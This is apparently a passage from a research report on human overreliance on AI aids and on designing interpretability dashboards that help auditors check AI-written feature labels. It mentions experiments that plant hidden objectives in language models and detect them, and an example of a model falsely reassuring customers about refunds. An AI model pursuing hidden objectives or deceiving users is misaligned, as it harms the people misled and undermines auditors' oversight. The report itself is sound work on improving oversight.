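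Without any AI, the clinicians' accuracy was 73.0%. The biased model lowered it by 11.3 percentage points, and adding heatmaps recovered only about two of those. That difference could be due to chance, with a 95% confidence interval from 2.7 points worse to 7.2 points better. Heatmaps may therefore still help, but even a 7.2-point gain would leave about a third of the drop in accuracy.

Jabbour's explanation is that a clinician has to understand both the heatmap and what it means. A clinician who sees a bright patch over a bone will notice the mistake only if they realise that the patch marks what the prediction was based on and that bone density is a poor reason to diagnose pneumonia. An auditor reading a feature's top-activating texts has a similar task. The texts may show that the label "deception" is wrong, but the auditor has to work out what they do have in common.

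Heatmaps may not add much to a sound model either. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a review, describes an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. They were right 82.5% of the time on their own, 87.7% with the AI's prediction, and 88.5% with both the prediction and a heatmap. The gain from adding the heatmap was not statistically significant.

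### Annotations on brain scans

A larger experiment with brain scans had a more encouraging result. *Underreliance Harms Human-AI Collaboration More Than Overreliance in Medical Imaging* (Gaube, Jussupow and colleagues, 2024) tested how well 125 radiologists, other physicians and medical trainees could detect bleeding inside the skull. Everyone reviewed the same 50 patients in three separate sessions, once without AI, once with the AI's prediction, and once with the prediction plus annotations on the scan. The annotations made people less likely to reject correct advice and improved their performance, particularly on difficult cases with bleeding.

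*Explainable AI Improves Diagnostic Accuracy in Brain Scans* (Yesil, 2026) reports on a study, later published in *The Lancet Digital Health*, in which correct AI advice with annotations multiplied the odds of a correct diagnosis by 1.84 compared with no AI. That would raise the accuracy of a clinician who is right 80% of the time alone to about 88%. This figure includes the benefit of the advice itself, and it covers only cases where the AI was right. It is good evidence that annotations can reduce underreliance, but it doesn't show that they help anyone notice an error.

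Gaube and colleagues conclude that underreliance did more harm than overreliance, but that depends partly on how often the aid is wrong. Their AI was right in 80% of cases, so each session gave people 40 chances to reject good advice and only 10 to accept bad advice. If clinicians rejected 10% of correct suggestions and accepted 30% of wrong ones, they would reject four good suggestions and accept three bad ones. If the aid were wrong 38% of the time, which is how often Delphi's labels failed Parkhamchuk and Payne's check, the same habits would lead them to reject about three good suggestions and accept about six bad ones. Overreliance is therefore the greater risk for an auditor whose aid is that unreliable.

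### When is it worth checking?

The annotations may have worked better than the heatmaps because they were easier to check. If a mark on a scan is supposed to show a bleed, a radiologist can look at that spot and see whether there is one.

SmarterArticles' *When AI Should Not Explain Itself* (2026) describes a more direct test of this idea by Vasconcelos and colleagues (2023). Across five experiments, 731 people worked through mazes with help from a simulated AI. The researchers argued that people weigh the effort of engaging with an explanation against the benefit. The difficulty of the maze, the difficulty of the explanation and the money at stake all changed how much people overrelied on the AI. Earlier experiments may have found explanations useless because they didn't make checking easier.

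A simple version of the trade-off is that a check is worth making if

$$q \, d \, L > c$$

A check is worth making when $qdL > c$, where $q$ is the person's estimate of the chance that the output is wrong, $d$ is the chance that a check would reveal the error, $L$ is the loss from accepting a wrong output, and $c$ is the time or effort the check takes. Suppose an auditor thinks that 20% of labels are wrong, that reading a feature's activating texts would expose half of the wrong ones, and that believing a wrong label wastes an hour. The check then saves an expected $0.2 \times 0.5 \times 60 = 6$ minutes. If it takes 10 minutes, a sensible auditor who counts only the lost time will skip it. If an explanation points to the few texts that matter and cuts the check to two minutes, the auditor should make it.

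An explanation can also discourage checking. A confident paragraph may lower $q$ by making the output seem more trustworthy, and a long or technical one may raise $c$. The same explanation could have both effects on one reader and neither on another, so it isn't surprising that the experiments disagree.

People are usually less calculating than this account implies, and it can't explain every failure. The students who supervised the simulated space capsule often made the effort to open all the readings they needed and still missed the contradiction.

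### Do fluent explanations hide errors?

*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (Cohen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments that show how much the task matters. In the first, 27 students solved visual puzzles by choosing the picture that completed a pattern. They answered each puzzle alone, again after seeing an AI's answer, and a third time after seeing either a written explanation or a heatmap.

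Students' accuracy rose from 37.0% to 49.8% when they saw the AI's answer, then fell to 48.8% when they saw the explanation. Their confidence on a five-point scale barely changed with the answer (3.66 to 3.61) but rose to 3.81 with the explanation. The explanation did not make them better at catching errors. On puzzles where the AI was wrong and the student had initially disagreed with it, students were right 33.7% of the time both before and after the explanation.

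In the second experiment, Cohen and colleagues gave 100 students 10 hard puzzles each and divided the students into five groups of 20. One group had no AI. Another saw only an AI's answer, and the other three saw the answer with a written explanation, a heatmap or the AI's probability for every option. The AI was wrong on four of the 10 puzzles. A student counted as catching an error only if they chose the correct answer instead of the AI's.

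Students with written explanations caught 13 of 80 errors (16.2%), while those with probabilities caught 30 of 80 (37.5%). The first version of the paper, titled *The Persuasion Paradox*, stated in its abstract that fluent explanations systematically increase people's confidence in AI and their reliance on it. According to SmarterArticles, the researchers revised the paper in August 2026, changed its title and removed the word "persuasion". The revised version reports that the overall difference in error-catching across the four displays was not statistically significant (p = .055). If the displays made no difference, results at least this uneven would still occur in about one in 18 experiments.

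Factors other than fluency may also explain part of the gap. The written explanations came from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, while the probabilities came from DCNet, a network trained on such puzzles. The two groups therefore saw different systems' mistakes, and one system's may have been easier to spot. A list of probabilities also shows which option the AI ranked second, which could have helped a student who doubted its first choice find the right answer.

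In the third experiment, written explanations did best. Eighty students answered 10 questions from the LSAT, the US law school admission test, with help from a model that was again wrong on four of the 10:

| What students saw besides the AI's answer | Followed correct answers | Caught errors | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| Explanation written by a language model | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |
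| Explanation written by an expert | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| Probability of each option | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |

The model's explanations helped students both accept correct answers and reject wrong ones, so the effect wasn't just a general increase in trust. The group that read them was the only one to beat the AI's own accuracy of 60%. The differences between the LSAT groups were statistically significant, but Cohen and colleagues report exactly the same test result for error-catching and overall accuracy, so one of the two may be a copying mistake. They took the expert explanations from *Does the whole exceed its parts?* by Bansal and colleagues (2021). They also cite that paper for the point that people working with an AI often do no better than the stronger of the two alone.

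One likely reason for the reversal is that an LSAT question and its explanation are both text. If the explanation is that an argument relies on confusing correlation with cause, a student can reread the argument to check. A written account of a visual pattern is harder to check because the reader first has to turn it back into shapes. Cohen and colleagues also point out that the model, the quality of its explanations and the spread of its probabilities all differed between the tasks, so the experiments can't isolate the cause. Even students with the best display missed more than half of the errors.

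Whether people notice that an aid is wrong also depends on how well they know the subject. HospiMedica's *New Study Highlights Benefits and Risks of AI Explanations in Clinical Diagnosis* (2026) reports an experiment by Xu and colleagues in which members of the public judged whether moles were cancerous and clinicians diagnosed skin conditions. Every kind of explanation made the public more accurate, largely because they deferred to the AI. Explanations written by a language model raised the public's confidence even when the AI was wrong. The clinicians resisted wrong advice better and did best with no explanation.

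The public also often found vague or generic reasons more convincing, perhaps partly because a vague reason is hard to contradict. In the invented explanation of the refund conversation, the claim that the agent "knows" its reassurance is false may go unchallenged for the same reason.

Small changes in format can matter too. *LLM Reasoning Format Shapes Radiology Accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which radiologists made the best diagnoses when a language model gave step-by-step reasoning. A list of possible diagnoses, a format more familiar to doctors, made them more likely to follow wrong suggestions. Junior doctors in the ECG experiment, by contrast, did better with four printed diagnoses than with none, but the right answer was always among those four.

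An explanation of an LSAT answer can help a student judge whether the answer is right, even if it has nothing to do with how the model reached it. Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, distinguishes an explanation's faithfulness, meaning how closely it reflects what the model did, from its plausibility to readers and its usefulness. An auditor is trying to learn about the model, so a clear and persuasive explanation could still lead to the wrong conclusion if it isn't faithful.

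### Three ways to state how reliable an aid is

A display can also tell people how far to trust an output without explaining it. It might show one of these figures:

- Overall accuracy is the share of all outputs that are right, such as "80% of this tool's labels are correct".
- Case-level confidence is the estimated chance that this particular output is right, such as "95% for the label on feature 4127".
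- Performance on similar past cases is the share of comparable outputs that turned out to be right, such as "60% of the labels we checked on features this rare were correct".

Overall accuracy is the same for every output, so it can't help people choose which outputs to doubt. The other two figures vary from output to output, and they can help if they tend to be lower when the aid is wrong.

*Beyond Predictions* (Behzad, Gurney and colleagues, 2025) compared all three in a study of 272 people recruited online. Participants saw details such as a person's age, education and job, and decided whether that person earned more than $80,000 a year. They made 40 decisions for a bonus and learned after each one whether they had been right. The AI was wrong in eight of the 40 cases.

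The AI was a random forest, a large set of decision trees whose predictions are averaged to give a confidence score. To measure performance on similar cases, the researchers trained another tree to predict where the AI would make mistakes. This tree sorted people into groups, and the display showed the AI's accuracy for the relevant group (for example, 82.5%) beside its overall accuracy of 80%.

The researchers deliberately chose the cases so that these figures would be misleading for half of the AI's mistakes. In that half, the AI was wrong but its confidence and its accuracy on similar people were both above 80%. In the other half, both were below 80%. The last two columns of the table give the odds of following a wrong suggestion, relative to people who saw the suggestion alone:

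| What people saw | Correct decisions | Odds when the figure was misleadingly high | Odds when the figure was suitably low |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 78.0% | | |
| Suggestion only | 79.0% | 1 | 1 |
| Suggestion and overall accuracy | 79.6% | 1.31 | 1.38 |
| Suggestion and confidence | 82.5% | 2.79 | 0.61 |
| Suggestion and accuracy on similar people | 81.5% | 1.88 | 0.55 |

Telling people that the AI was 80% accurate overall did not significantly improve their decisions. They followed its suggestions more often, and the increase was about the same for correct and incorrect suggestions, though only the increase for correct ones was statistically significant. The accuracy figure seems to have encouraged people to trust the AI in general.

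People who saw the confidence score or the accuracy on similar people did significantly better than those with no AI, but they made only one or two more correct decisions out of 40. The researchers also recruited the group without AI separately instead of assigning people to it at random, so the fairer comparison is with people who saw only the suggestion. Judging by the standard errors in the paper, the advantage of the confidence score over the suggestion alone is borderline, and the advantage of the accuracy on similar people could easily be chance.

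Neither figure made people measurably better at rejecting wrong suggestions overall. They rejected more wrong suggestions when the figure was low and accepted more when it was high, and the two effects roughly cancelled out. Accuracy improved mostly because people followed the AI more often when it was right.

*Beyond Confidence Scores* (2026), a later article by Wang and others from the same team, applies these results to medicine. It states that the similar-case figure was especially valuable when the AI was wrong but confident. The original data don't support such a strong claim. In those cases, people who saw the figure were more likely to follow the AI than people who saw only its suggestion. They were somewhat less likely to follow it than people who saw the confidence score, but that difference was not statistically significant.

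The similar-case figure may still be a better choice because it comes from a count of past results, so an auditor can ask which cases were included and how many there were. A confidence score can be just a number that the system computes about itself. But the count is only useful if "similar" is defined sensibly. The tree in this experiment predicted the AI's mistakes with only 66% accuracy on data where guessing would have scored 50%.

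### Why trusting the right outputs may not be enough

People can respond sensibly to a confidence score without making better decisions. Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020), in *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration*, had 72 online workers predict whether people earned more than $50,000. After 20 practice cases, each worker made 40 predictions. For each one, they saw information from an AI and then chose whether to keep their own prediction or use the AI's. Some workers saw the AI's confidence as a frequency, such as "correct 6 times out of 10" on similar people. The researchers had confirmed that these figures were accurate.

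Workers who saw the AI's confidence score used its prediction more often when the score was above 80%. Workers who didn't see the score relied on the AI about equally at every level of confidence. But showing the score did not improve the accuracy of workers' final predictions.

To see why, let $s$ be the score on the screen. A person should follow the AI whenever

$$P(\text{AI right} \mid s) > P(\text{person right} \mid s)$$

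A confidence score can improve decisions only if it identifies cases where the person is the better judge. In this experiment, people were not the better judges at any level of confidence, because examples that were hard for the AI were also hard for them. Overall, the workers were right 65% of the time on their own, compared with 75% for the AI. If the AI is right 60% of the time on a set of cases and a person is right 55% of the time, the person has good reason to doubt the AI but will still be right less often by overruling it.

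Zhang and colleagues expect confidence scores to help more when people and the AI make different mistakes. Such a difference wasn't enough in a skin cancer experiment in *Designing for Appropriate Reliance* (2024), which studied how to present an AI's uncertainty. Without the AI, participants were right in 53% of 750 decisions. The AI was much more accurate, though its lead was smaller on some images. With its help, participants' accuracy rose to 67%, still below the AI's. Their accuracy rose on every image the AI had classified correctly and fell on every image it had got wrong.

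Zhang and colleagues also tried explaining the predictions with a bar for each attribute, such as age or occupation. They hoped people would recognize a doubtful prediction by its lack of strong bars. The explanations had no detectable effect on when people used the AI's prediction, but only nine people took part in this test.

### When a confident score is wrong

A score that draws auditors' attention to doubtful outputs also leaves them paying less attention to the rest. In an online fact-checking experiment, Agarwal and Moehring (2025) found that people put in less effort when the AI's prediction was confident, as the trade-off above predicts. If a score of 95% lowers the auditor's estimate of $q$ from 20% to 5%, a check that was worth six minutes of the auditor's time is now worth only a minute and a half.

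Whether this does more good than harm depends on how accurate the score is. Suppose a dashboard has 1,000 labels, 800 with a score of 95% and 200 with a score of 60%. Without scores, auditors catch 40% of the wrong labels. With scores, they catch 15% of the wrong labels marked 95% and 70% of those marked 60%. These are the results if the high scores are accurate, and if the labels marked 95% are really right only 85% of the time:

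| | Scores accurate | High scores too high |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong labels marked 95% | 40 | 120 |
| Wrong labels marked 60% | 80 | 80 |
| Missed without scores | 72 | 120 |
| Missed with scores | 58 | 126 |

Accurate scores reduce missed errors from 72 to 58, but 34 of those 58 are on labels marked 95%, which auditors are least likely to recheck. Without scores, only 24 of the 72 missed errors are on those labels. If the high scores are inflated, auditors miss slightly more errors than they would without scores.

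In the LSAT experiment, the model often gave a very high probability to its wrong answers, which may be why students who saw the probabilities did no better overall than those who saw only the answers. Scores for feature labels have a further problem. A detection score of 0.95 comes from an easy test and doesn't mean the label has a 95% chance of being right.

A more radical response to uncertain outputs is to let the AI decide the cases it is confident about and give people only the doubtful ones. Agarwal and Moehring conclude that the best policy for their fact-checking task is to do this and also show people the AI's predictions on the doubtful cases, though showing the predictions adds almost nothing once the AI decides the confident cases. When Cohen and colleagues applied a similar rule to their puzzle data after the experiment, accuracy rose from 60.5% to 69.5%, but the share of the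 AI's errors caught fell from 37.5% to 31.2%. That trade-off may be good when every mistake matters equally, but it is worse for an auditor searching for a single hidden behaviour, because a person would never see a confidently mislabelled feature.

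## How should a feature dashboard present a label and its uncertainty?

A confidence score helps auditors find doubtful labels, but it also gives them a reason to skip wrong labels that have high scores. A dashboard should therefore make it easy to compare each label with the evidence. The experiments with clinicians, other decision-makers and AI auditors suggest seven design choices. No published experiment appears to have tested any of them on people auditing a language model, so the case for each is indirect.

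| Design choice | Error it targets | Where the evidence comes from | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| The auditor writes a reading before the label appears | Anchoring on a wrong label | Online tasks and veterinary radiology | Time, and auditors who cling to their own reading |
| Texts come from the whole activation range and include near misses | Labels that fit only the strongest activations | Tests of labels | More texts to produce and read |
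| Contrary examples are as prominent as the label | Selective testing | Medicine and other decision tasks | Good labels can look doubtful |
| The topic, state and causal claims have separate evidence marks | Unsupported explanations | Model audits | More tests, and marks that become a shortcut |
| The card gives two rival labels | Settling on the first plausible label | Medicine and online tasks | Both labels may be wrong |
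| A counterfactual test is one click away | Skipping a check that takes too long | Online tasks and work with vision models | Computing time, and overconfidence after a successful test |
| The screen lists what the tool can't see | Omission errors | Model audits | One more notice that people may ignore |

### Should the auditor read the texts before the label?

Doctors and pilots use checklists and deliberate pauses to interrupt snap judgements. Researchers call these steps cognitive forcing functions, and *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) describes how designers of AI tools borrowed them.

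Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested three versions on 199 people recruited online. Participants looked at photographs of meals, picked out the ingredient highest in carbohydrates and chose a replacement with a similar flavour. A simulated AI explained its suggestions but picked the wrong ingredient in a quarter of the meals. Some people saw its suggestion immediately. Others had to answer first, wait 30 seconds or click a button to see it. The table gives the share of answers that named the right ingredient to remove:

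| | No AI | Immediate suggestion | Forced thinking |
|---|---|---|---|
| All meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Meals the AI got wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Meals the AI got right (approximate) | 40% | 72% | 67% |

Forced thinking more than tripled people's success when the AI was wrong, though they still did much worse than people with no AI. It made almost no difference overall. The last row, calculated from the other two, suggests that people lost about 5 percentage points on the meals the AI got right. If an aid is wrong in a share $e$ of cases, the net change in percentage points is roughly

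$$19e - 5(1-e)$$

This comes to a gain of about 4 points if 38% of outputs are wrong, the rate at which Delphi's labels failed a manual check, and a loss of about 3 points if 10% are wrong. Forced thinking therefore suits unreliable labels better than reliable ones, although the 5-point loss used in this calculation is uncertain.

People found the forced versions more complex. Those who liked or trusted their version more tended to do worse when the AI was wrong, so user ratings are again a poor guide to good design.

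Buçinca and colleagues conclude that forced thinking mainly benefited people who enjoy demanding mental work. The evidence is mixed. When the AI was wrong, these people's rate of fully correct answers, including the best replacement, rose from 2% to 11%, while everyone else's rose from 3% to 6%. But both groups got much better at finding the right ingredient to replace, by 21 and 17 points respectively.

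The three forced versions did about equally well, so the experiment doesn't show that answering first is better than waiting. *Who Goes First?* (2022) tested answering first on 19 veterinary radiologists, who checked 40 X-rays of dogs for 33 possible findings. Eleven saw the AI's assessment from the start, and eight recorded their own diagnoses before seeing it. When the AI flagged a finding, radiologists who saw the flag from the start reported the finding 71% of the time, compared with 65% for those who diagnosed first.

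This reduction in anchoring did not improve accuracy, which was 91% for radiologists who saw the AI's advice immediately and 90% for those who diagnosed first. The AI's own accuracy was 94%, so being less influenced by it was not much of an advantage. Radiologists who diagnosed first revised only 70 of 10,560 diagnoses, about 5% of the number on which they had disagreed with the AI. They found the AI useful for 17% of the images, while the other group found it useful for 36%. Writing an answer first may therefore make people anchor on their own answer instead of the AI's.

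Forced thinking has also failed. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites an experiment with 373 people in which three forcing methods did not reduce bias from AI recommendations about psychiatric patients' risk of violence. A milder approach is to give people only part of an explanation. *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making* reports that this reduced overreliance in two experiments, one where 264 people looked for the shortest path through a network and one where 210 people corrected short texts.

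A feature dashboard could hide the label until the auditor has read the activating texts and written one sentence about what they have in common, then show the label beside that sentence. Auditors might be more willing to revise a description than a verdict, though nobody has tested this.

Hiding the label won't work if the auditor found feature 4127 by searching for "deception". The dashboard could instead send the feature, mixed with a few unrelated ones, to a colleague who did not run the search. At two minutes per feature, 300 features would take 10 hours, so it makes sense to require a written reading only for features an auditor plans to cite in a report.

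### Evidence for and against rival labels

Someone who has to wait for a recommendation still reacts to it. Miller (2023), in *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!*, compares an aid that delays its recommendation to an opinionated friend who pauses before speaking. The aid helps only with the option it recommends. *What Does Explainable AI Mean in Practice?* (2025) calls the usual approach "recommend and defend".

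Miller proposes that the person choose which hypotheses to examine and that the software provide evidence for and against each one. In his example, a doctor examines a skin lesion that could be any of seven conditions. The software narrows these to three without recommending one. When the doctor selects basal cell carcinoma, the software lists the lesion's location, colour, scarring and bleeding as evidence for that diagnosis, and its asymmetry, itchiness and recent change of colour as evidence against. *Visual Evaluative AI* (2024) describes a working version for images of skin cancer.

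In Rudolph's study of trainee anaesthetists, those who fixed on one diagnosis did poorly, and those who kept an open mind did not do much better. The best performers quickly formed a hypothesis and then looked for evidence against it. This suggests that a dashboard doesn't have to hide its label indefinitely, as long as it helps the auditor try to refute the label.

*From Evidence to Decision* (2024) gives the most favourable test of Miller's proposal. The researchers asked 302 people to judge whether the prices of 12 houses were low, medium or high, with help from a model that was wrong about six of them. One group saw the model's prediction and the evidence behind it. Another saw the evidence for and against each price level, but not the prediction.

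When the model was wrong, people who saw its prediction gave the same answer 73.9% of the time, compared with 53.3% for people who saw evidence on every option. The evidence also made people disagree with correct predictions more often (24.4% versus 17.8%). By the same arithmetic as for the meals, showing evidence instead of the prediction is worthwhile only if the model is wrong more than about 24% of the time. That figure is a lower bound, because a person who rejects a wrong price can still choose another wrong one.

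Balanced evidence can also be misleading. For one house, all the evidence favoured a medium price and there was strong evidence against a high one. Every participant chose medium, but the actual price was high.

*An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework* (2024) found no benefit. In this experiment, 375 people in Germany estimated the probability that each of four individuals earned more than the median income. The researchers used the Brier score, the average squared gap between the stated probability $p_i$ and the outcome $o_i$, which is 1 if the person earned more and 0 otherwise:

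$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(p_i-o_i)^2$$

Lower scores are better, and always answering 50% gives 0.25.

| What people saw | Brier score | Seconds per estimate |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 0.200 | 41 |
| Recommendation only | 0.173 | 41 |
| Evidence for and against | 0.185 | 56 |
| Recommendation and evidence | 0.201 | 57 |
| Buttons that revealed the evidence | 0.230 | 52 |

The differences in Brier scores could be due to chance, but the differences in time between the groups with evidence and the other two were statistically significant. The version closest to Miller's proposal, where people clicked to see the evidence, had the worst average score. When asked how they had decided, people in that group mentioned 1.6 personal characteristics on average, compared with 3.1 among people with no AI. The people who clicked to see evidence may have considered fewer details, or written less about them.

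The two experiments may disagree partly because their models differed in quality. The house-price model was wrong half the time, so people gained by ignoring it. The income model would have been right about 15 of the 20 people in the sample, so hiding its recommendation withheld useful information.

Miller acknowledges that people may ignore evidence just as they ignore explanations, that his approach probably takes more mental effort, and that simple recommendations may be better for decisions at scale. Nobody can weigh the evidence on millions of features, so a dashboard needs single labels for searching. Once the auditor opens a feature, the dashboard could show a rival label, such as "people quarrelling" beside "deception", along with texts for which the two labels lead to different predictions.

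A second language model could write the rival label after reading the same activating texts. The four diagnoses printed on the ECGs included the right one, but both of these labels may be wrong, so the dashboard should offer "neither" as an answer.

### What existing dashboards put beside a label

Neuronpedia already provides texts from different parts of a feature's activation range. According to Li and colleagues, its data for Gemma 2 features come from 36,864 passages of 128 tokens each. But GPT-4o-mini wrote the labels from the top-activating passages, so an auditor may see a wide range of texts beneath a label that describes only those that activate the feature most strongly.

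Dugan, McDougall and colleagues (2026), in *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders*, used a wider range of activation strengths to write the labels themselves. Their system judges whether a person or an AI wrote a text, and explains each decision by listing the features that contributed most. They divided each feature's texts into bands by activation strength, added texts that did not activate it, and gave a language model a sample from every band. To score the label, they had a language model guess the band of each of 50 other texts, then calculated the rank correlation between the guesses and the real bands.

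In *Reference Feature Atlases for Mechanistic Auditing of Language Models*, Wu and Che (2026) built a dictionary of features shared by several models so that auditors wouldn't have to interpret each new model from scratch. They treated every automatically written label as a hypothesis.

| | Neuronpedia | Dugan and colleagues | Wu and Che |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status of the label | A description, with a score for some features | A description with a score | A hypothesis |
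| How to check it | The auditor tries new texts | The score must pass a minimum, such as 0.7 | Held-out texts and altered prompts |
| Effect on the output | The auditor steers the model | A figure for the effect of switching the feature off | Interventions on the feature |

A minimum score makes sense for the text detector because its final step uses only the features that pass. In an audit of a language model, features with low scores still influence the model, and auditors would miss that influence if a dashboard hid them. The cut-off is also imprecise, because with 50 texts, a measured correlation of 0.70 is compatible with a true value from about 0.52 to 0.82.

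Sampling the whole range still leaves out near misses, texts that fit the label but don't activate the feature, or that activate it without fitting the label. Dugan and colleagues describe a feature that activates on "Tom" only after "Hello". If every "Tom" in the collection follows "Hello", the label will probably omit this condition and still get a perfect score. In an informal check, they had language models write search patterns to match some of their labels. About half of the labels were nearly perfect, and the others were too broad to varying degrees.

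A person who knows which texts to try can find such limits quickly. In a demonstration of ConceptViz, an expert user examined a feature related to heroic films. It fired on entertainment franchises such as Harry Potter but not on Hercules or Sun Wukong, the Monkey King of Chinese legend. A user who saw only the top texts could easily have taken it for a feature about heroes in general.

A dashboard could have a language model write near misses in advance or choose them from existing texts. Choosing informative examples reduces the number needed. In tests on vision networks, Oikarinen and colleagues evaluated labels just as accurately with about one-thirteenth as many images when a model selected the most informative ones.

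The dashboard should show the contrary examples beside the label, at the same size. The warning that helped people with the odd apartment suggests that pointing auditors to the relevant evidence can help. Examples alone could make a good label look bad, however, because almost any label will have a few glaring exceptions among 10,000 texts. The dashboard should therefore also give the rate, such as "inactive on 3 of 20 new texts about deception", and let the auditor open all 20.

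### Separate marks for topic, state and cause

The dashboard could list the topic, state and causal claims about feature 4127 on separate lines, each marked "supported", "contradicted" or "not tested" beside its results. Every line would start as "not tested". An auditor could then see which claims the evidence supports, which a single score can't show.

A dashboard needs more than one score for each feature, because a better label score doesn't mean that the feature matters more. In the text detector, the label for the word "potential" scored 0.884, and switching that feature off changed the detector's output by 0.52 log-odds on average. A label about reviewers asking for more information scored slightly lower, at 0.866, but switching off its feature had about twice the effect (1.00).

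Wu and Che similarly count a feature's activity on a prompt as evidence about the audited model only if the model makes strong use of the feature's direction, the activity matches the difference in behaviour, or an intervention changes the behaviour. Any one of these is enough, so a feature could qualify without a causal test. A dashboard that marked each kind of support separately would show when that test is missing.

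The argument for this choice is that, in audits, a feature's topic was often a poor guide to its role, as with the "deception" features in the party game. But separate marks might not make auditors more careful. They might count marks instead of reading the results, and accept "supported" without question. Showing the number of test texts beside each mark would help a little, because "supported, 4 texts" looks weaker than "supported, 200 texts".

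### Would a warning on every label help?

Printing "An AI wrote this label and it may be wrong" on every card is the simplest way to convey uncertainty, but auditors may start to dismiss a warning they see so often, as clinicians do with many drug interaction alerts. *Using shared clinical decision support to reduce adverse drug events* reports that clinicians override between 49% and 96% of these alerts, with a median of 87%. *An Evaluation of Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts Produced by Clinical Decision Support Systems* found that physicians at one hospital overrode 92% of 7,098 alerts.

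The clinicians in these figures may have had good reason to override the alerts. At another hospital, which issued an average of 48 alerts per admission, a later review found 92% of them clinically insignificant, so a doctor could have overridden that 92% without making a mistake. But *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* explains that overriding can become a habit, which leads clinicians to miss the alerts that matter.

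More alerts seem to make this worse. *Pharmacists' Perceptions on Safety Alerts of the Drug Utilization Review (DUR)* cites a finding that acceptance falls by about 30% with each additional alert. If that rate held, clinicians would accept the tenth alert about 4% as often as the first. In a British study cited by *Integrating clinical decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing patterns*, nurses who received more than 20 alerts per shift reported a greater loss of vigilance than those who received fewer than 10. That study relied partly on self-reports and can't establish that the alerts caused the loss.

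A warning on every label would also contain no information about which labels to doubt. Suppose that 76 of 200 labels are wrong, or 38%. If every label has a warning, the chance that a label with a warning is wrong is still 38%. Now suppose the dashboard warns only about labels that fail a test with near misses:

| Invented example | Labels | Wrong | Share wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| With a warning | 50 | 40 | 80% |
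| Without a warning | 150 | 36 | 24% |

This warning gives the auditor a good reason to stop. But almost half of the wrong labels have no warning, so the dashboard shouldn't mark the 150 labels without one as safe.

The hospital with 48 alerts per admission cut them by 75% after a redesign, and clinicians accepted the new system more readily. Other hospitals have ranked alerts by severity or required a written reason for overriding a serious one. These methods have proved workable at single hospitals, which is encouraging but limited evidence. An audit team could likewise require a written reason whenever an auditor cites a label that has failed a test.

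### A test that takes one click

The maze experiments in *Explanations can reduce overreliance on AI systems during decision-making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2023) suggest that an auditor is more likely to check a label if checking is easy. For feature 4127, a button could rerun the refund conversation once with a real refund and once without the accusation. It could also generate 20 replies with the feature switched off and 20 with an unrelated feature switched off.

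Dugan and colleagues ran another kind of test on the text detector. They had a language model rewrite documents to remove only what a feature's label described, then checked whether the detector's output changed as much as the feature's estimated importance suggested. The rank correlation between the change in output and the estimated importance was 0.69 to 0.81 for peer reviews, but only 0.36 to 0.62 for more varied texts. An auditor could test a "deception" label the same way, by removing the deception from a conversation while keeping the quarrel.

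Providing a button doesn't guarantee that anyone will press it or learn from the result. In the income experiment, the people who had to click for evidence did no better than anyone else. But the specialists who investigated a vision model all used their slider, and they resemble auditors more closely because they knew they were looking into mistakes. To be safe, the dashboard could run the standard tests automatically for any feature an auditor adds to a report.

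Quick tests can also create false confidence. If the model invents a refund in 15 of 20 ordinary replies and in 12 of 20 with the feature switched off, the difference could easily be chance. A fall from 15 to 7 would be much harder to explain by chance. Even then, if switching off the unrelated feature reduces the number just as much, auditors learn little about feature 4127 from the result. The screen should therefore show all three counts together instead of a message that the test succeeded.

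### What the tool cannot see

A feature dashboard can't display a concept that has no feature in the dictionary. Wu and Che measured how much their shared dictionary missed. They trained versions of it on four models, then applied each version to a fifth, held-out model. These versions failed to account for 59% of the variance in the activations of one held-out model, Mistral, and 73% for the other, Qwen. For the models used in training, the figures ranged from 31% to 53%.

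They then trained a second dictionary on what the shared one had missed. To test it, they planted three hidden objectives in each held-out model, including promoting a fictional dessert brand. In all six cases, the second dictionary's top-ranked feature corresponded to the planted objective. An auditor who saw only the shared features might have missed these objectives. But they were narrow and distinctive, so a subtler objective could be harder to find.

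Auditors can easily mistake a figure such as 73% unexplained variance for the share of the model's behaviours that the tool misses. The two can differ because part of the variance can matter much more or much less to an answer than its size suggests. Auditors would also soon stop noticing the same figure on every card, as clinicians do with routine drug alerts. The figure belongs in the audit summary, where somebody has to decide whether a search that found nothing is reassuring. The card should list gaps specific to the feature, such as calm lies that it misses or languages in which nobody has tested it.

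### The "deception" card, before and after

All the numbers on both versions of this card are invented. The ordinary card for feature 4127 would read like this:

> **Deception**
> Detection score: 0.90. Fires on 1% of texts.
> Top texts: a con man's sales pitch, a perjury trial, an unfaithful husband, a poker bluff.
> Promoted tokens: "lied", "pretending", "fake".

Nothing on it is false, but everything an auditor sees at first glance supports the label.

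The new card opens with 12 texts and no label. Four come from the top of the activation range, four from the middle and bottom, and four are near misses. The auditor writes, "Arguments, mostly about someone lying." The card then reveals two labels, "deception" and "people quarrelling", above the results for 80 new texts:

| Kind of text | "Deception" predicts | "People quarrelling" predicts | Feature fires on |
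|---|---|---|---|
| Lie during a quarrel | Fires | Fires | 16 of 20 |
| Calm lie | Fires | Silent | 1 of 20 |
| Honest quarrel | Silent | Fires | 16 of 20 |
| Calm, honest text | Silent | Silent | 1 of 20 |

The two middle rows decide between the labels, so the card puts them in bold type and links them to the texts. The promoted tokens still appear, as evidence for "deception". Below the table are the three claims:

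- **Topic:** "Deception" is contradicted and "people quarrelling" is supported, based on 80 texts.
- **State:** The claim that the model is representing deception is contradicted in this conversation. The feature's strength is 3.1 in the original, 3.0 when the refund really went out, and 0.2 when the customer doesn't accuse the company of lying.
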